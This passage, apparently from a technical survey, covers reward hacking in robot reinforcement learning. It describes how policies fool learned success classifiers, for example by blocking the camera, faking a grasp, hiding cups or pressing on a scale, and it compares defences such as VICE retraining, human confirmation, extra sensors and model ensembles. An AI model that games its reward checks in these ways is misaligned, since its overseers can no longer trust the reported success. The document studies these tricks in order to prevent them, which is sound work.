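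Well-calibrated beliefs would offer some protection. If cups to which the model assigns a 3% chance of being gone really are gone 3% of the time, hiding cups cannot raise the reward on average. Training would instead favour hiding places where the model's estimates are overconfident.

### Training a classifier on its own mistakes

Many robot systems get their reward from a success classifier, a neural network that estimates from images whether the task is done. In *SERL*, a software package for training physical robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn that a policy may discover states that fool such a classifier. The package therefore includes VICE, a method from *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) that keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns. The designer supplies examples of success, and VICE labels everything the policy does as failure. If the robot discovers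 that blocking the camera scores well and does it often, the classifier is trained on many such images labelled as failures, and the score for blocking the camera falls.

VICE also labels the robot's real successes as failures, but they can still earn reward. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy images, the best possible classifier gives each kind of image a score of e/(e + v), where e is its share of the examples and v is its share of the policy's images. A blocked view never occurs in the examples, so its score drops to 0. Images of real success occur in both sets, and they still score 0.5 when they are equally common in each. But a fake that looks exactly like a success gets the same score as a success, however often the classifier trains.

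In simulation, a four-legged robot trained with VICE ended 0.62 units from its goal on average, compared with 3.93 for one trained with a fixed classifier. An arm that pushed a cylinder ended 0.11 units from the goal with VICE and 0.25 with the fixed classifier. The fixed classifier was a weak baseline, because its examples of failure came only from random behaviour. VICE also needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success per task.

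Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced that number by asking a person for help. At fixed intervals, their program shows the person the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks whether the task is done. Active learning more often picks the images a classifier is least certain about, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well, because the errors a policy exploits are confident false successes.

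They tested the method on a real arm, starting from 80 images of success per task. The person answered 25 to 75 questions per task, fewer than one for every 200 steps. The table gives success rates over ten trials:

| Source of reward | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
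| VICE and questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Fixed classifiers with a person at the controls

Later results show that a fixed classifier can be good enough. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system in which a person can take over the robot during training. To train the classifier for each task, they collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes, then added more where the classifier made mistakes. The classifier was usually more than 95% accurate on test data. The robots learned to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt, and succeeded in 100% of trials on every task, compared with an average of 49.7% for policies that only imitated people.

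The classifiers must have made fewer false reports in the situations the robots reached than their 95% accuracy suggests, because that figure sounds too low when false reports add up over an episode. The extra examples probably helped, as did the person whose demonstrations and corrections kept the robot close to normal ways of doing the task. The toy search of Hu and colleagues, which also relied on demonstrations, fits this explanation. Its duck and pineapple policies both completed the full bookshelf task in 44.4% of trials, even though the duck's reward was much noisier.

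Other researchers have had less success with learned classifiers. In *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), replacing a person's reward labels with a classifier lowered the success rate to 60% on an insertion task and saved no training time. According to the paper, false positives while the robot was recovering from errors caused this. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) has a person judge success because objects that block the view make classifiers unreliable in delicate industrial work.

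A classifier can also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues' EvoHIL system updates its classifier during training, and it labels an image as a success only if a person confirms it. If the classifier reports a success that nobody confirms, the robot still receives the reward, but the image enters the training data as a failure, so the classifier's mistakes can't become examples of success. The system adopts a new version of the classifier only if that version is at least 92% accurate on held-out examples, with successes and failures weighted equally.

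In a task where a robot arm pushed candy, the scene changed twice during training. By the end, the updated classifier agreed with the person's labels about 96% of the time, while the original classifier's agreement had fallen to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. These figures come from single runs and measure agreement with the person's labels, not whether the task succeeded.

A classifier trained on a person's confirmations can prefer the wrong images if the person misses some successes. Suppose the person confirms 90% of real successes on the near side of the table but only 30% on the far side. If a near-side image shows a real success half the time, the person will confirm it with probability 0.45. If a far-side image always shows a real success, the person will confirm it with probability 0.30, so the classifier learns to prefer the more doubtful near-side image. Zhang and colleagues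 acknowledge this bias and accept it in exchange for fewer false successes.

### Which failures should a reward model learn from?

Visual reward models can learn from failures too. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) fine-tuned Liang and colleagues' model Robometer on failures from four sources: a person guiding the arm through mistakes, the initial policy's attempts, videos of human hands, and simulation. They trained a real arm on three tasks and ran 20 trials of each. The arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer and in 60% to 73% with the fine-tuned versions.

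Training with the original Robometer model did the most harm on the cup-stacking task, where it lowered the success rate from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave about half the maximum score before the robot had moved anything. The reward also included a person's label for whether each episode had succeeded, but a correct label at the end did not make up for misleading scores during the episode.

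Failures that a person staged by guiding the arm gave the best average, but the gap between the best and worst sources was eight trials out of 60. As few as five to ten recordings per task were enough. The recordings of the policy's own attempts were made before reinforcement learning began, so they could not include tricks that the policy learned later. The experiment supports training on realistic failures, but it doesn't test the constant retraining that VICE uses.

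### Evidence from outside the camera

A second camera would show that the simulated hand only seemed to grasp the ball, a trick that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes to the single point of view. It would also reveal a cup hidden behind the robot's arm, but it would not help if the tracker had swapped the names of two identical cups.

Sensors that don't depend on images fail in different situations from cameras. A scale under the bin isn't affected by reflections and keeps working when the arm blocks the camera. But it can't distinguish a red cup from a blue one of the same weight, and the robot could raise the reading by pressing on the bin with its gripper. A radio tag in each cup, with a reader in the bin, would identify cups that look the same, but the robot might trigger the reader by holding a cup just above the bin. The program can prevent both tricks by taking the reading only after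 the arm withdraws.

These sensors take work to install. Singh and colleagues list earlier robots that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and an accelerometer to measure a door's movement. Each new task needed new equipment, and the robots could not learn in places that lacked it. Singh and colleagues learned rewards from images to avoid these problems.

A simulator supplies every object's true position without the installation. If the designer can't write a formula for success, they can use the re-rendered reward from *CriticHack* instead. The designer still has to build an accurate copy of the scene, and exact positions don't fix a bad formula, as in the flipped Lego brick example.

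### Why several models can share one mistake

A cheaper way to add evidence is to run several detectors or reward models on the same images. The program can pay only when all of them report success, or it can subtract a penalty when their scores disagree:

reward = average score − k · standard deviation of the scores

The penalty k reduces rewards that only some of the models would give. If every model labels the measuring jug "red cup", the standard deviation is zero and the robot gets the full reward. Agreement is evidence of success only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

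The earlier example of the cup behind the bin shows how much this matters. Before training, the robot succeeds in 0.25% of attempts, and the detector mistakes another 1% for successes. Suppose a second detector also misreads 1% of attempts, the program pays only when both report success, and neither misses a real one. If training makes rewarded episodes 1,000 times more likely relative to the rest, the result depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap:

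| Attempts that both detectors misread | Real successes after training | False successes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (all errors shared) | 19% | 74% |
| 0.5% (half shared) | 29% | 59% |
| 0.01% (almost none shared) | 69% | 3% |

When the two detectors share half their errors, adding the second halves the number of false successes on the original test images. After training, false successes still outnumber real ones two to one, because training has shifted the policy toward situations that both detectors misread.

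Visual reward models may share errors because many build on similar vision-language models and, as Thiruvenkadam and colleagues note, the large robot datasets used to train them consist mostly of successful demonstrations. On the *CriticHack* drawer task, RoboReward 8B gave the wrong drawer nearly the maximum score, so it could rarely have vetoed a high score from Robometer. The small success classifier could, because it was trained on labelled examples of the wrong drawer. The second model's training therefore matters more than the number of models.

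### The cost of being strict

Requiring more evidence also leaves more real successes without a reward. If five detectors each independently miss 10% of real successes and the program requires all five to agree, it rewards only 59% of them. For a robot that succeeds in 2% of its attempts, this lowers the chance of receiving at least one reward in the first 100 attempts from 87% to 70%. If a strict classifier rewards only 30% of successes, the chance falls to 45%. In runs without a reward, the robot would learn nothing from those 100 attempts.

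Demonstrations reduce this problem by providing examples of success before the robot can produce its own. HIL-SERL begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations. EvoHIL also lets a person trigger the reward by confirming a success that the classifier missed. Both methods use human time instead of robot time.

A strict check can also change how the robot does the task, as with the detector that recognised only cups lying on their side. If a second look from above misses cups against the wall of the bin, the robot will learn to aim for the middle.

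The table shows how each defence would affect four errors in the cup scene. The retraining entries assume that the robot produces the error during training and a person labels it correctly.

| Defence | Red cup on the table hidden or missed | Phantom red cup in the bin | Names of two identical cups swapped | Jug or blue cup labelled "red cup" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count unseen cups as unfinished | Stops it | Can make it worse | No effect | No effect | Binned cups out of view go unpaid |
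| Pay only after a second look | Stops it | Stops brief ones | No effect | Helps if another view gives the right label | Longer episodes, fewer rewards |
| Compute reward from beliefs or history | Stops it if the beliefs are accurate | Stops brief ones | Helps if the record shows how the cups moved | No effect | Beliefs are hard to interpret |
| Retrain on false successes | Stops it if the image shows a difference | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Human labels, some missed successes |
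| Scale under the bin | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Helps if the weights differ | New equipment for each task |
| Radio tags and a reader in the bin | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | A tag in every cup |
| Several models on the same images | Helps if the models' errors differ | Helps if the models' errors differ | Helps if the models' errors differ | Helps if the models' errors differ | More real successes go unpaid |
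| Simulator state | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | An accurate simulator |
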